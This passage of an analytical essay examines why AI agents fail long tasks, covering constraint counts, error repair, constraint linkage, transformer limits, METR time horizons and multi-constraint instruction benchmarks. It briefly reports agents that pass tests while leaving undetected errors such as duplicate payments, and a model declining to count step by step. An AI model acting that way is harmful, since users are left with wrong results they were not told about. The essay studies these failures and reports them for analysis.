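The most obvious objection to p^k is that agents can check their work. A programmer who makes a typing error on every page can still finish a program, because the compiler finds the errors. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of its failures, it satisfies a constraint either at the first attempt, with probability p, or after a repair, with probability r × (1 − p). The formula becomes

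joint success rate = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^k

The new factor (1 − r) shrinks the error rate. When p is 99%, success falls to 50% at 69 constraints if no errors are caught, at 138 if half are caught, and at 693 if 90% are caught. Success still falls by a constant factor with each added constraint, but more slowly.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks but only 32.8% in web tasks, usually within two or three steps. Using those shares for r would move the 50% point from 69 constraints to about 153 for desktop tasks and 103 for web tasks. Among runs that contained errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. This supports the idea that one remaining failure is enough to make a task fail, although easier tasks may also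 have errors that are easier to repair. Not every error violates a constraint, though, since about a fifth of the runs with no repairs still succeeded.

Agents do much worse with errors that produce no warning. Turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, for example, returns a message that the change succeeded. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models by restarting them just after such errors. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and 27% with repair instructions. These figures are lower partly because the test is stricter. Full recovery required finishing the whole task and, in some settings, telling the user about the error. Some errors were also impossible to undo. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original test had left the error in place, sometimes including a duplicate payment. An agent's measured recovery rate can therefore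 depend on which constraints the test checks.

Often the agent has the information it needs and doesn't use it. Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed its own chat account, examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample leaves out runs that succeeded because an agent noticed its mistake, so it can't be used to estimate r overall. Wang and colleagues also calculated the effect of repair in an example where an agent has a 3% chance of introducing an error at each step and an unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Without repair, the agent has about a 5% chance of being free of errors after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, that rises to about 60%.

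With enough checking, the number of steps can have little effect on reliability. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system solved a 20-disk puzzle in more than a million steps by generating at least three answers for each step and choosing between them by vote. Without error correction, a model could make no more than about one error in 1.5 million steps to have a 50% chance of doing the same. Voting works well when each step has one right answer and the model's errors are independent, but it doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. If a model answers correctly 99% of the time, a majority of three independent answers is right 99.97% of the time, which raises the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success from 69 to about 2,300.

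The formula for repair also assumes that a repaired constraint stays repaired. In one part of Dokme and colleagues' test, open-weight models corrected the error in 57 runs after receiving repair instructions, but later undid the correction in 10 of those runs. When constraints interact, repairing one can also break another that the agent had already satisfied.

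## The case for how constraints are linked

The formula p^k gives an agent the same chance of success on any two tasks with six equally easy constraints. The case for measuring how constraints are linked is that the agent's chance also depends on how many of them it has to consider at once, which can't be determined from the number of constraints alone.

### Timetables with six constraints

Suppose an office has three time slots for meetings, and each constraint keeps two meetings out of the same slot because somebody has to attend both. Seven meetings form a chain with six constraints if the first mustn't clash with the second, the second with the third, and so on up to the seventh. The first meeting can go in any of the three slots, and each later one can go in either of the two slots not used by the meeting before it, so there are 3 × 2^6 = 192 valid timetables. Someone who schedules the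 meetings in order only has to remember which slot the previous meeting is in.

Four meetings that all clash with one another also have six constraints, one for each pair. No timetable works with three slots, because the first three meetings fill them. A fourth slot would allow 24 valid timetables, but whoever placed the last meeting would have to remember all three earlier choices.

Counting constraints predicts the number of valid timetables correctly for the chain but not for the group of four. In a random timetable, any two meetings land in different slots two times out of three, so six constraints would all hold in (2/3)^6 of timetables, or 8.8%, if they were independent. The chain's seven meetings can be placed in 2,187 ways, and that share of them is exactly 192, the correct number. The group's four meetings can be placed in 81 ways, so the same calculation predicts about seven valid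 timetables, but there are none. The prediction fails because the group's constraints interact. If meeting A avoids both B and C, then B and C have only two slots left between them, and their chance of avoiding each other drops from two thirds to a half.

The chain has more meetings than the group of four, but how the constraints are linked matters even when the number of meetings is the same. Six meetings in a ring have almost twice as many valid timetables as six meetings in two separate groups of three, although both arrangements have the same number of constraints and every meeting has exactly two others to avoid.

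| Which meetings mustn't clash | Meetings | Valid timetables predicted from the count | Actual valid timetables | Earlier choices to remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each with the next, in a chain | 7 | 192 | 192 | 1 |
| One with all the others | 7 | 192 | 192 | 1 |
| Each with the next, in a ring | 6 | 64 | 66 | 2 |
| All within each of two groups of three | 6 | 64 | 36 | 2 |
| All with one another | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

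### Measures built for people

Researchers who study human work and thinking tried to measure linkage long before AI agents existed. Wood's *Task complexity* divides complexity into three kinds, which it calls component (the number of acts and information cues), coordinative (the ties between them) and dynamic (how much they change over time). The chain of seven meetings has more component complexity than the group of four, but the group has more coordinative complexity. If people keep canceling, dynamic complexity rises for both.

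Experiments don't always separate these kinds of complexity. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) used the first two kinds to design three increasingly complex tasks about a simulated factory. They gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. People with the chatbot reported less mental effort overall and finished the less demanding tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as complexity rose. The researchers had expected this, since comparing several facts is harder when they are scattered through a conversation than when they are all on one screen. But the harder tasks had more cues and took more work to combine them, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness or the amount of information could also have contributed.

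In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (1998), Halford, Wilson and Phillips defined a task's complexity as the number of interacting variables that a person must hold in mind together at its hardest step, regardless of the total amount of work. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but none of them is demanding. Choosing a restaurant by price relates two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how much money matters, the choice relates three. If hunger also makes people extravagant, except when they are really poor, it relates four.

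Relating four variables at once is much harder than relating them in two separate pairs. If each variable has ten possible values, each pair has 100 combinations, for a total of 200, while all four together have 10,000. A short sentence can be hard for the same reason. In "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", a reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once.

Halford and colleagues estimated from earlier studies that adults can relate about four variables at a time. Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain tested that limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) by asking 30 academics to complete written descriptions of bar graphs. A graph of a two-way interaction might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Each further variable changes the effect of the others. To keep the amount of information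 constant, the researchers compared two simpler interactions with one more complex interaction that had the same total number of bars. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. A typical comment about the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back," according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). The sample was small, but this is good evidence that, for people, the links between variables affect difficulty separately from the amount of information.

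Halford and colleagues also devised a test of whether variables interact. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. Someone can split these facts into a list of who plays which game and a list of where each game is played, then recover the original facts by joining the lists. But if Mark also played soccer at the school, joining the lists produces the false fact that John played soccer at the school, so person, game and place have to be considered together. The same test could apply to an agent's task. If each pair of choices appears in some acceptable combination but the full set of choices isn't acceptable, checking pairs won't be enough.

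People stay within the limit by splitting a task into steps or by combining several variables into one, as a speedometer combines distance and time. But the combined variable holds less information, so someone who sees only the speed can't tell how it would change if the journey took longer. Experts know more ways to combine variables usefully, so the same task can be less complex for them. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (Beckmann and Goode, 2017) likewise defines complexity by how many cues someone has to process in parallel, and relates it to the person and the situation as well as the task.

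John Sweller, an educational psychologist, applied a similar idea to learning. Andy Matuschak's notes on *Element interactivity* include Sweller's 1994 definition, in which elements interact "if they must be assimilated simultaneously" but not if a learner can take them in one at a time. In a photo editor, the keyboard shortcuts don't interact, so a beginner can learn them in any order, but the controls for color, darkness and contrast do, because adjusting one changes the best setting for the others.

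The limit of four describes human memory, and there is no reason to expect the same limit in a language model that can process a whole book at once. Halford and colleagues also assume that people use the least demanding strategy available, and agents have different strategies. The idea of judging a task by its hardest step instead of its total length may still apply to agents.

### Measures from computer science

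Computer scientists can measure linkage without referring to human memory, most simply by counting the variables in each constraint. In a satisfiability problem, a solver has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds, where a clause is a condition like "A is true or B is false". If every clause has two variables (2-SAT), a known method solves every case quickly. Setting one variable either satisfies a clause it appears in or forces the value of the other variable, so the solver can follow the forced values until they end or contradict each other. If every clause has three variables (3-SAT), when one variable fails to satisfy a clause, the solver may still have to choose between the other two, and no known method is fast in every case.

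**Treewidth** measures how tangled a constraint graph is. To calculate it for a timetable, a solver removes the meetings from the graph one at a time. Before removing a meeting, it lists the combinations of slots the neighboring meetings could take that leave a slot for this one. That list becomes a new constraint linking the neighbors to one another. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbors any meeting has when the solver removes it, using the removal order that keeps this number lowest. It is 1 for the chain, 2 for the ring and 3 for the group of four.

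If each choice has d options and the treewidth is w, the longest list has at most d^w entries. The work therefore grows exponentially with treewidth but only in proportion to the number of choices. A chain of 700 meetings takes about a hundred times as much work as a chain of seven. With three possible slots per meeting, raising the treewidth from 1 to 10 increases the maximum list length from 3 entries to 59,049. This suggests that a long task with simple links could be easier than a short task with tangled ones.

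Treewidth can also make a task look harder than it is. If a host has $200 for ten dishes, the budget links every dish to every other, so the treewidth is 9. With five options per dish, a list of the combinations for nine dishes could have almost two million entries. But a host who keeps a running total has to remember only that total, which has at most 201 possible values in whole dollars. Counting variables per constraint also exaggerates the difficulty, because the budget is a single constraint on ten variables.

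Treewidth also doesn't measure how much damage a late change can do. In the table above, the chain and the arrangement in which one meeting must avoid all the others both have a treewidth of 1 and allow 192 valid timetables. Moving a meeting in the chain can break at most two constraints, but moving the central meeting in the other arrangement can break all six. Changing a database schema can similarly break many parts of a program that rely on it. To apply any of these measures to ordinary work, someone has to draw the graph, which some researchers have tried to do from records of agents at work.

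### When more constraints make a task easier

Extra constraints can remove choices, and with them the need to search. If someone fixes the time of every meeting in the chain, the constraint count rises from 6 to 13, but the agent only has to copy down the times. Under the formula p^k, however, every added constraint should lower the chance of success.

Random 3-SAT problems get harder and then easier to solve as the number of clauses per variable grows. When there are fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, almost all large random problems have a solution, and above that ratio almost none do. Search programs take longest on problems near this threshold. When there are few clauses, many settings of the variables work, so a program soon finds one. When there are many, a wrong guess leads to a contradiction after a few more choices, so the program can rule out large groups of settings early.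 Near the threshold, a program may set most of the variables before a contradiction shows that one of its first choices was wrong.

A calculation that only counts clauses puts the threshold too high. Each clause excludes one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a random setting satisfies it with probability 7/8. With n variables and m clauses, the average number of solutions is

2^n × (7/8)^m

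which falls to one when there are 5.19 clauses per variable. At the actual threshold, a problem with 100 variables has 427 clauses and an average of roughly 200,000 solutions. Yet about half of such problems have none, because a few of the others have enormous numbers of solutions and pull up the average.

These results describe programs that search systematically, and an agent may not work that way. It could fail an easy problem with many clauses because it overlooked one. Experiments on language models near the threshold can show whether they fail more often because they overlook a clause or because the search is hard. Finding a solution is also different from recognizing that none exists. Four meetings that all conflict with one another can't fit into three slots, but this is easy to notice, and an agent that reports it has arguably done its job.

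### How much a transformer can combine at once

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, parts called attention heads pass information to each token from the ones before it. Several researchers have tried to prove that this design limits how many pieces of information a model can combine before it produces its next token.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied questions that join two facts. A prompt might list everyone's mother, then list each woman's job, and then ask what John's mother does. In their proof, Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of jobs, and Xavier has to answer. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace gives him the name of John's mother. Faye doesn't know which woman matters, so she has to send him her whole list, which takes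 n × log₂ n bits if there are n women and n possible jobs. If she sends less, two different lists will sometimes produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which one she has.

A single transformer layer is limited in the same way as Xavier. With H attention heads that each pass on d numbers of p bits, it receives at most H × (d + 1) × p bits about Faye's list. For example, 16 heads with 64 numbers of 16 bits each can carry 16,640 bits, which is enough for about 1,570 women. If the list needs twice as many bits as the layer can carry, the layer gives a wrong answer at least a sixth of the time, averaged over all possible lists and questions.

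This limit applies to a single layer, while real models have dozens, and Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou acknowledge that their proof does not extend to more than one. They also note that the list of mothers plays only a minor part in the proof, so the difficulty is less in joining two facts than in moving the right entry from a long list to where the model needs it.

A different argument applies to models with any fixed number of layers. Before such a model writes anything down, its calculation needs working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Complexity theorists widely believe that this is too little to solve every 2-SAT problem, or every reachability problem, which asks whether a route connects two points in a network. If they are right, every such model must fail at these problems beyond some size, but the argument doesn't give that size. An ordinary computer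 solves 2-SAT quickly, so the argument also shows that a task's difficulty depends on what is solving it.

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit that is meant to apply at realistic sizes. It uses a simplified model of a transformer called a bounded attention prefix oracle. Wherever the input is split in two, the model can answer using everything in the second part, a short summary of the first, and a few tokens picked individually from the first. It has to write the summary without knowing what comes next. A problem is easy in this model if the size of the summary and the number of picked tokens can stay fixed however long the input gets, and hard if either has to grow.

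The model distinguishes sharply between combining two things and combining three. Suppose a list contains 100 numbers below 10,000 and the last one is 4,000. If the task is to find one other number that brings the total to a multiple of 10,000, attention can check each number separately, because only 6,000 works. If the task is to find two other numbers that bring the total to a multiple of 10,000, separate checks aren't enough, because 1,000 is useful only if 5,000 is also on the list. Schnabel and colleagues proved that finding one number is easy in their sense and finding two is hard. Reachability is also hard.

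The experiments mostly matched these predictions. Without written reasoning, versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini usually did well on the easy problems at every length, but none did better than guessing on the hard ones with 200 items. The models were also much more reliable at finding a single negative hotel review among positive ones than at deciding whether most reviews were positive.

A problem can be hard in this sense without having linked constraints, as the hotel reviews show. Deciding what most reviewers think is hard in the model because the summary has to include a running count, which grows slowly with the number of reviews. But no review constrains any other, and a person with a pencil would find the job tedious rather than difficult. The theory measures how much information a model has to carry forward at once, and interacting constraints are only one reason that amount can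 be large.

### What written-out reasoning changes

A model that writes down intermediate results can reread them later, as the person with the pencil does. Schnabel and colleagues proved that written-out reasoning removes the limit in principle. With a summary of two bits and three selected tokens at each step, their model can solve any problem a computer can solve, although it may need an impractical number of steps. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 did very well on the hard problems when it could reason at length, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens.

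The important quantity is then how much reasoning a problem needs. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou had already proved that a one-layer model needs more and more written steps to follow long chains of facts as the lists grow. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proved that for majority, the search for two matching numbers and reachability, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. The paper also tested GPT-5.2 on inputs of increasing size, up to 101 items for the first two problems and 101 points for reachability. With reasoning turned on, the model was almost always right, and its token use rose roughly in line with the input. Its accuracy soon fell to chance when reasoning was turned off.

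With written reasoning limited to 50 or 100 words, models recovered only part of the lost accuracy on matching and reachability, but 200 words were enough even at the largest size. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to count in its visible answer on the majority task, it often refused to count one item at a time or jumped straight to a wrong total. So even when a step-by-step method provably exists, a model may not use it.

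Some problems need much less reasoning than the size of the input suggests. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to read. If the chain gets longer as the list grows, this is hard to do without written reasoning, but written reasoning needs only one token per link. Following ten links through a list of a million entries takes about ten tokens, while deciding whether most of the entries are positive takes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list. The number of tokens depends on dependency depth in the first task and on input size in the second, so neither measure can replace the other.

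An agent that writes down each timetable slot as it assigns it has to look back at one earlier entry in the chain and three in the group of four, both of which are manageable. Linkage becomes a problem when the number of earlier choices that matter keeps growing with the task, or when the agent has to undo choices it has already written down.

The proofs also leave out tools, as Tomlinson and colleagues point out. An agent can write its constraints in a form that a scheduling program can read and let the program do the search. The shape of the graph then affects how long the program runs, while the agent has to find every constraint and state it correctly. Its chance of doing that depends mainly on how many constraints there are and how easy they are to find, so the p^k calculation applies again.

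## How well human time predicts what agents can do

Even if constraints and dependencies are what make tasks hard, human time could be the more useful measure in practice if it predicts agents' results well. METR's data allow the most detailed test for software, and other researchers have made similar comparisons for office work, desktop computing and math.

### From human time to difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. To measure how hard each task was for AI, separately from how long it took people, they used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing for inferring a question's difficulty from which students answer it correctly. If 20 of the 26 systems pass one ten-minute task and only five pass another, the second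 is harder for AI, even though people need ten minutes for both. Latent difficulty is the difficulty that statisticians infer from such results.

In their main model, a system with ability α passes a task of latent difficulty θ with probability p, where

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

and β is the same for every system. The model treats θ as the sum of a value predicted from human time, an adjustment shared by similar tasks, and an adjustment for the individual task. METR's method requires the predicted value to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve joined from several pieces, and required only that it never fall.

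The spline could have been straight, and it nearly was for most of the range, but it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows a tenfold gain for both. Tasks in the flat stretch still vary in difficulty, so either their difficulty is hard to predict or something other than human time would predict it better.

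Time horizons are also unstable when success rates barely change with task length. Suppose an agent passes 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is about 8 minutes, but an improvement of only two percentage points at every length would raise it to 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also tested their curve on unseen tasks, because a more flexible curve can fit existing data better just by fitting noise. They divided METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four groups at a time and predicted the results in the fifth. Both versions of their model beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these systems, the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest agents, the line and the spline gave nearly the same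 results.

METR had already suggested using a spline, but wanted a method that was easy to understand. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) tested a separate spline for each system, but this didn't predict unseen tasks any better. The most accurate curve it compared was simpler than METR's usual one, because it gave every system the same slope. Either success falls about equally steeply for weak and strong systems, or METR has too few tasks to detect the differences. Equal slopes would fix the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. Ord's half-life model and the model in which only the hardest subtask counts also fix it, so this result doesn't favor either one.

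Nguyen and Fithian conclude that human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite. They judge this against a line on which human time would account for half the variation in latent difficulty. Their difficulty estimates partly depend on human time, though. If almost every system passes a task or almost every system fails it, the results don't show exactly how hard it is, and the model relies more on how long people took.

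*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by estimating latent difficulty from passes and failures alone before comparing it with human time. On METR's original 170 tasks, latent difficulty and the logarithm of human time shared 81% of their variation. This is the best evidence that human time tracks something real about how hard software tasks are for AI.

Both studies cover tasks that take people from seconds to many hours, and a wide range makes a predictor look better. Age predicts height very well between birth and 20, but hardly at all between 18 and 20. Similarly, human time helps predict whether an agent is likelier to pass a one-minute task or an eight-hour one, but it's little help in choosing between a five-minute task and a 20-minute one.

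Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores, α, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly once both were on the same scale. The scores matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability at software tasks even where its units of minutes and hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could bring another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one. This matters for interpreting the newest horizons because Kinniment and colleagues have since added much longer tasks.

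### Why repeated runs agree

Human time can predict average success well but still be a poor guide to any particular task. METR's repeated runs show how much depends on chance. Nguyen and Fithian calculated how often all of an agent's runs on a task would have the same result if the runs were independent and the odds of success depended only on the agent and the task's human time. They got about 60%, since agents nearly always pass the shortest tasks and often fail the longest ones every time. The runs actually all agreed in 83% of cases.

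For about two thirds of the tasks that METR rates at 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5's runs either all succeeded or all failed. These tasks are near GPT-5's horizon, where chance should matter most. Its fitted curve puts its success rate on tasks of that length between 45% and 58%, and at those rates eight independent runs would all have the same outcome less than 2% of the time.

This rules out the simplest models in which each step fails at random. If human time determined the number of steps and every step were equally risky, GPT-5 would succeed about half the time on every two-hour task. Differences in the number of constraints could explain some of the agreement, because tasks that take people equally long can have very different numbers of constraints. But those differences can't explain enough of it if all constraints are equally easy.

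An agent must pass each run 98.7% of the time to have a 90% chance of passing all eight. If it satisfies each constraint 99% of the time, the task can have only one constraint. For the same agent to have a 90% chance of failing all eight runs, the task would need about 430 constraints. Tasks that take humans a similar amount of time are unlikely to differ that much in their number of constraints. Some constraints are probably far harder for GPT-5 than others, and it fails the same ones on nearly every attempt. Broken tests could explain some of the tasks it always fails, but not the ones it always passes.

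Latent difficulty doesn't fully explain the agreement either. Nguyen and Fithian had to add a parameter for how closely runs of one system on one task resemble each other, because a system can do better or worse on a task than its general ability would suggest. This is a problem for all three positions, because a single number per task, whether a time, a constraint count or a treewidth, can't show that one agent finds the task easy while an equally capable agent finds it hard.

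A single trial can therefore predict whether an agent will pass a task better than the task's length can. Suppose GPT-5 has a 50% chance of passing each task in the third where its results were mixed. If it passes a task near its horizon once, it has a five in six chance of passing again. If it fails once, its chance of passing next time is only one in six, so retrying is much less useful than a 50% success rate suggests.

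### Beyond METR's tasks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks partly by how much the odds of failure rise when a task's length doubles. The odds rise by about 82% on METR's own tasks. METR considered the relationship between task length and failure too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful if the rise was below 28% for most models on a benchmark.

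Video length only weakly predicted whether models answered questions about videos correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On another video benchmark, METR counted only the length of the segments needed to answer each question. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time that length doubled, which could be due to chance. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps, because the questions stay about the same length.

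That explanation favors counting constraints over measuring time. However, the video results are weak evidence against human time as a predictor, because METR used the length of the videos, and a person who can skip through an hour-long video may need only two minutes to answer.

A strong relationship between human time and success can also reflect more than task length. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, success was even more strongly related to human time than on METR's tasks. METR suspects that the problems that took longer were also harder in other ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's success but not that of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the sample was small.

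*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found the flattest curve of success against human time. The study collected written answers from 41 models on 6,648 tasks from the US Labor Department's catalog of occupations. Workers with experience of each task judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits. They judged 60% acceptable on average, and a tenfold increase in human time lowered that share by only 6.6 percentage points. On GPT-5's METR curve, the same increase would lower a 60% success rate to 19%.

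| Tasks | Rise in the odds of failure when human time doubles |
|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | 82% |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 28% |
| Occupational tasks, steepest job family | 12% |
| Occupational tasks, all together | 8% |
| Occupational tasks, about half of job families | No clear rise |

A curve this flat produces implausible horizons. The models in the survey, some from 2023, would together have a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, compared with a little over two hours for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. Progress also looks different on a flat curve. In the survey, newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, whereas with METR's steep curve, a better model can suddenly complete tasks that its predecessors nearly always failed.

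Several features of the survey could have flattened the curve. Workers estimated the human times themselves, and most tasks took between one and ten hours, so even moderate errors in their estimates could hide much of the effect of task length. A worker reading a long report may also miss a mistake that an automatic test would catch. The models only had to write an answer, while METR's agents work through tools and can go wrong at many points.

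Mertens and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which the slope depends on how many steps of a task need the results of earlier ones. If so, job families would have different slopes because their tasks have different dependencies. But the slopes are calculated from durations and ratings, so we can't confirm this interpretation from them.

*OSWorld 2.0* falls between METR's results and the survey on how well human time predicts difficulty for agents. It counts a task as hard if five models averaged less than 30% of the available credit. By that definition, 44.4% of tasks with an estimated human time under 30 minutes were hard, compared with 57.4% of tasks between 30 minutes and two hours and 76.3% of longer tasks. Only 11.1% of the shortest tasks were easy for agents. In one task, a pop-up keeps moving around the screen. A person can close it without much thought, but an agent chooses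 where to click from a screenshot, and the pop-up has moved by the time it clicks. Counting constraints wouldn't predict this failure either, because closing a pop-up adds only one constraint.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, human time predicted whether agents finished a task better than it predicted how much progress they made. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks estimated to take a person under 45 minutes and none of those estimated to take over 163 minutes, although agents earned partial credit on the longest tasks. A constraint count would predict this pattern, since missing one condition is enough to fail a task.

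Math problems came closest to following a half-life. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analyzed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from a website that combines mathematics with programming. They sorted the problems into six groups by human time and compared each system's average success in each group with an exponential curve. The median R² was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. Using METR's method instead, they estimated a 50% horizon of 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4, the best system.

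But fitting six averages is a lenient test. Group averages can't distinguish random failures from fixed ones. Holmes and Schmitt also left out groups in which a system solved nothing. When they used seven or eight groups, the R² for GPT-5.4 fell from 0.99 to between 0.85 and 0.89.

They also point out that the usual explanation for an exponential curve, a long series of steps that can each go wrong, doesn't suit these problems well. A Project Euler problem often depends on finding a single mathematical idea, after which little work remains. If the curve fits even these problems, a good fit elsewhere is only weak evidence that steps fail independently.

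Human time may predict agents' effort better than it predicts their success. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer. On Project Euler, GPT-5.4 used about 4.4 times as many tokens per correct answer on problems that take people ten times as long, counting only problems it solved at least half the time. Human time could therefore be useful for planning how much work to allow an agent, even where it poorly predicts whether the agent will succeed.

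*BRIDGE* reverses the usual comparison by predicting human time from AI results. Liu and colleagues used METR's tasks to convert the latent difficulty inferred from those results into hours, then applied the conversion to hacking challenges. The R² was 0.45, well below the 0.81 on METR's tasks, but 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human times. The test excluded challenges that no model had solved. Across several benchmarks, the same method gave horizons that doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. This supports METR's trend, although the conversion to hours still depends on METR's human times.

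### Errors in the human times

METR had no usable human timing for 29% of its 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. METR checked such estimates against tasks that people had also completed, and concluded that 80% of them are within a factor of four of a task's true length. A single timed attempt isn't much better, with 80% within a factor of three. Averaging several attempts reduces the error.

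These errors make human time look like a worse predictor than it is. METR might list two tasks at two hours each when one takes an hour and the other takes four. But errors of this size can't explain why GPT-5 always passes some tasks near its horizon and never passes others. On GPT-5's fitted curve, an error of a factor of three would change a 50% chance of success to 71% or 29%. Changing it to the 98.7% needed to pass eight runs reliably would require an error of a factor of about 200.

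Random errors in task times also bias the horizons of the best agents. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones that METR overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam are more likely to have been lucky. The best agents then get credit for completing longer tasks than they did. METR estimated that correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out no change or a reduction of up to 60%. The same correction might raise their 80% horizons by about 20%.

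A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but excluding publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of those research tasks.

The shape of the curve can also make a model's horizon fall when its results improve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then predicts more successes on long tasks. Other reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

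Growth rates are much less sensitive to these errors. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and METR would be understating how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

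Even an accurate record of past growth may not be enough for a forecast. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four models of progress to METR's data. All four matched the existing results about equally well but predicted very different results for future agents.

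## What happens when instructions are added to one request

METR's tasks differ in many ways at once, so their results can't show how much each extra constraint adds to a task's difficulty. A more direct test gives a model the same kind of writing job repeatedly, with more instructions each time. These experiments usually involve one answer and no tools, so they test a model rather than an agent, but they come closest to changing only the number of constraints.

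Early benchmarks covered only a few constraints. IFEval, released in 2023, gave models one to three instructions per prompt and checked the answers with simple programs. FollowBench went up to five but used another model as the judge, which can hide failures. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods on prompts with ten instructions. When a program checked the answers, 21% satisfied all ten instructions, compared with 66% when GPT-4o was the judge.

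### Up to twelve constraints at a time

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts that combined 1 to 12 constraints from a pool of 36 types. One sample prompt, with four constraints, asks for a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses only words of up to eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Other constraints require sentences in alphabetical order, an exact number of characters, or the solution to a logic puzzle. A program checks each constraint, and the model passes only if it satisfies all of them.

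Across the 15 models, the average pass rate per constraint closely followed the formula

pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

so each added constraint cut the rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. Joint success fell much faster.

| Constraints (k) | Pass rate per constraint, average model | Joint success rate, average model | Pass rate per constraint, GPT-5.5 |
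|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 98% |
| 8 | 41% | 5.7% | 80% |
| 12 | 29% | 1.4% | 53% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, but even its joint success rate dropped below half at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus dropped below half at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other 12 models at three or fewer.

To keep longer lists from containing harder constraints, Vasileva used the same settings at every length (word counts of 40 to 60, for example) and shuffled the order of the instructions. The constraints in long lists were no harder on their own than those in short lists. Vasileva also sorted the prompts into easy, medium and hard thirds. With one constraint, models passed 94% of the easy prompts and 44% of the hard ones, but with nine to twelve, both rates fell to about 1.5%. The decline therefore isn't confined to hard constraints, although any two rates will look alike once both are close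 to zero.

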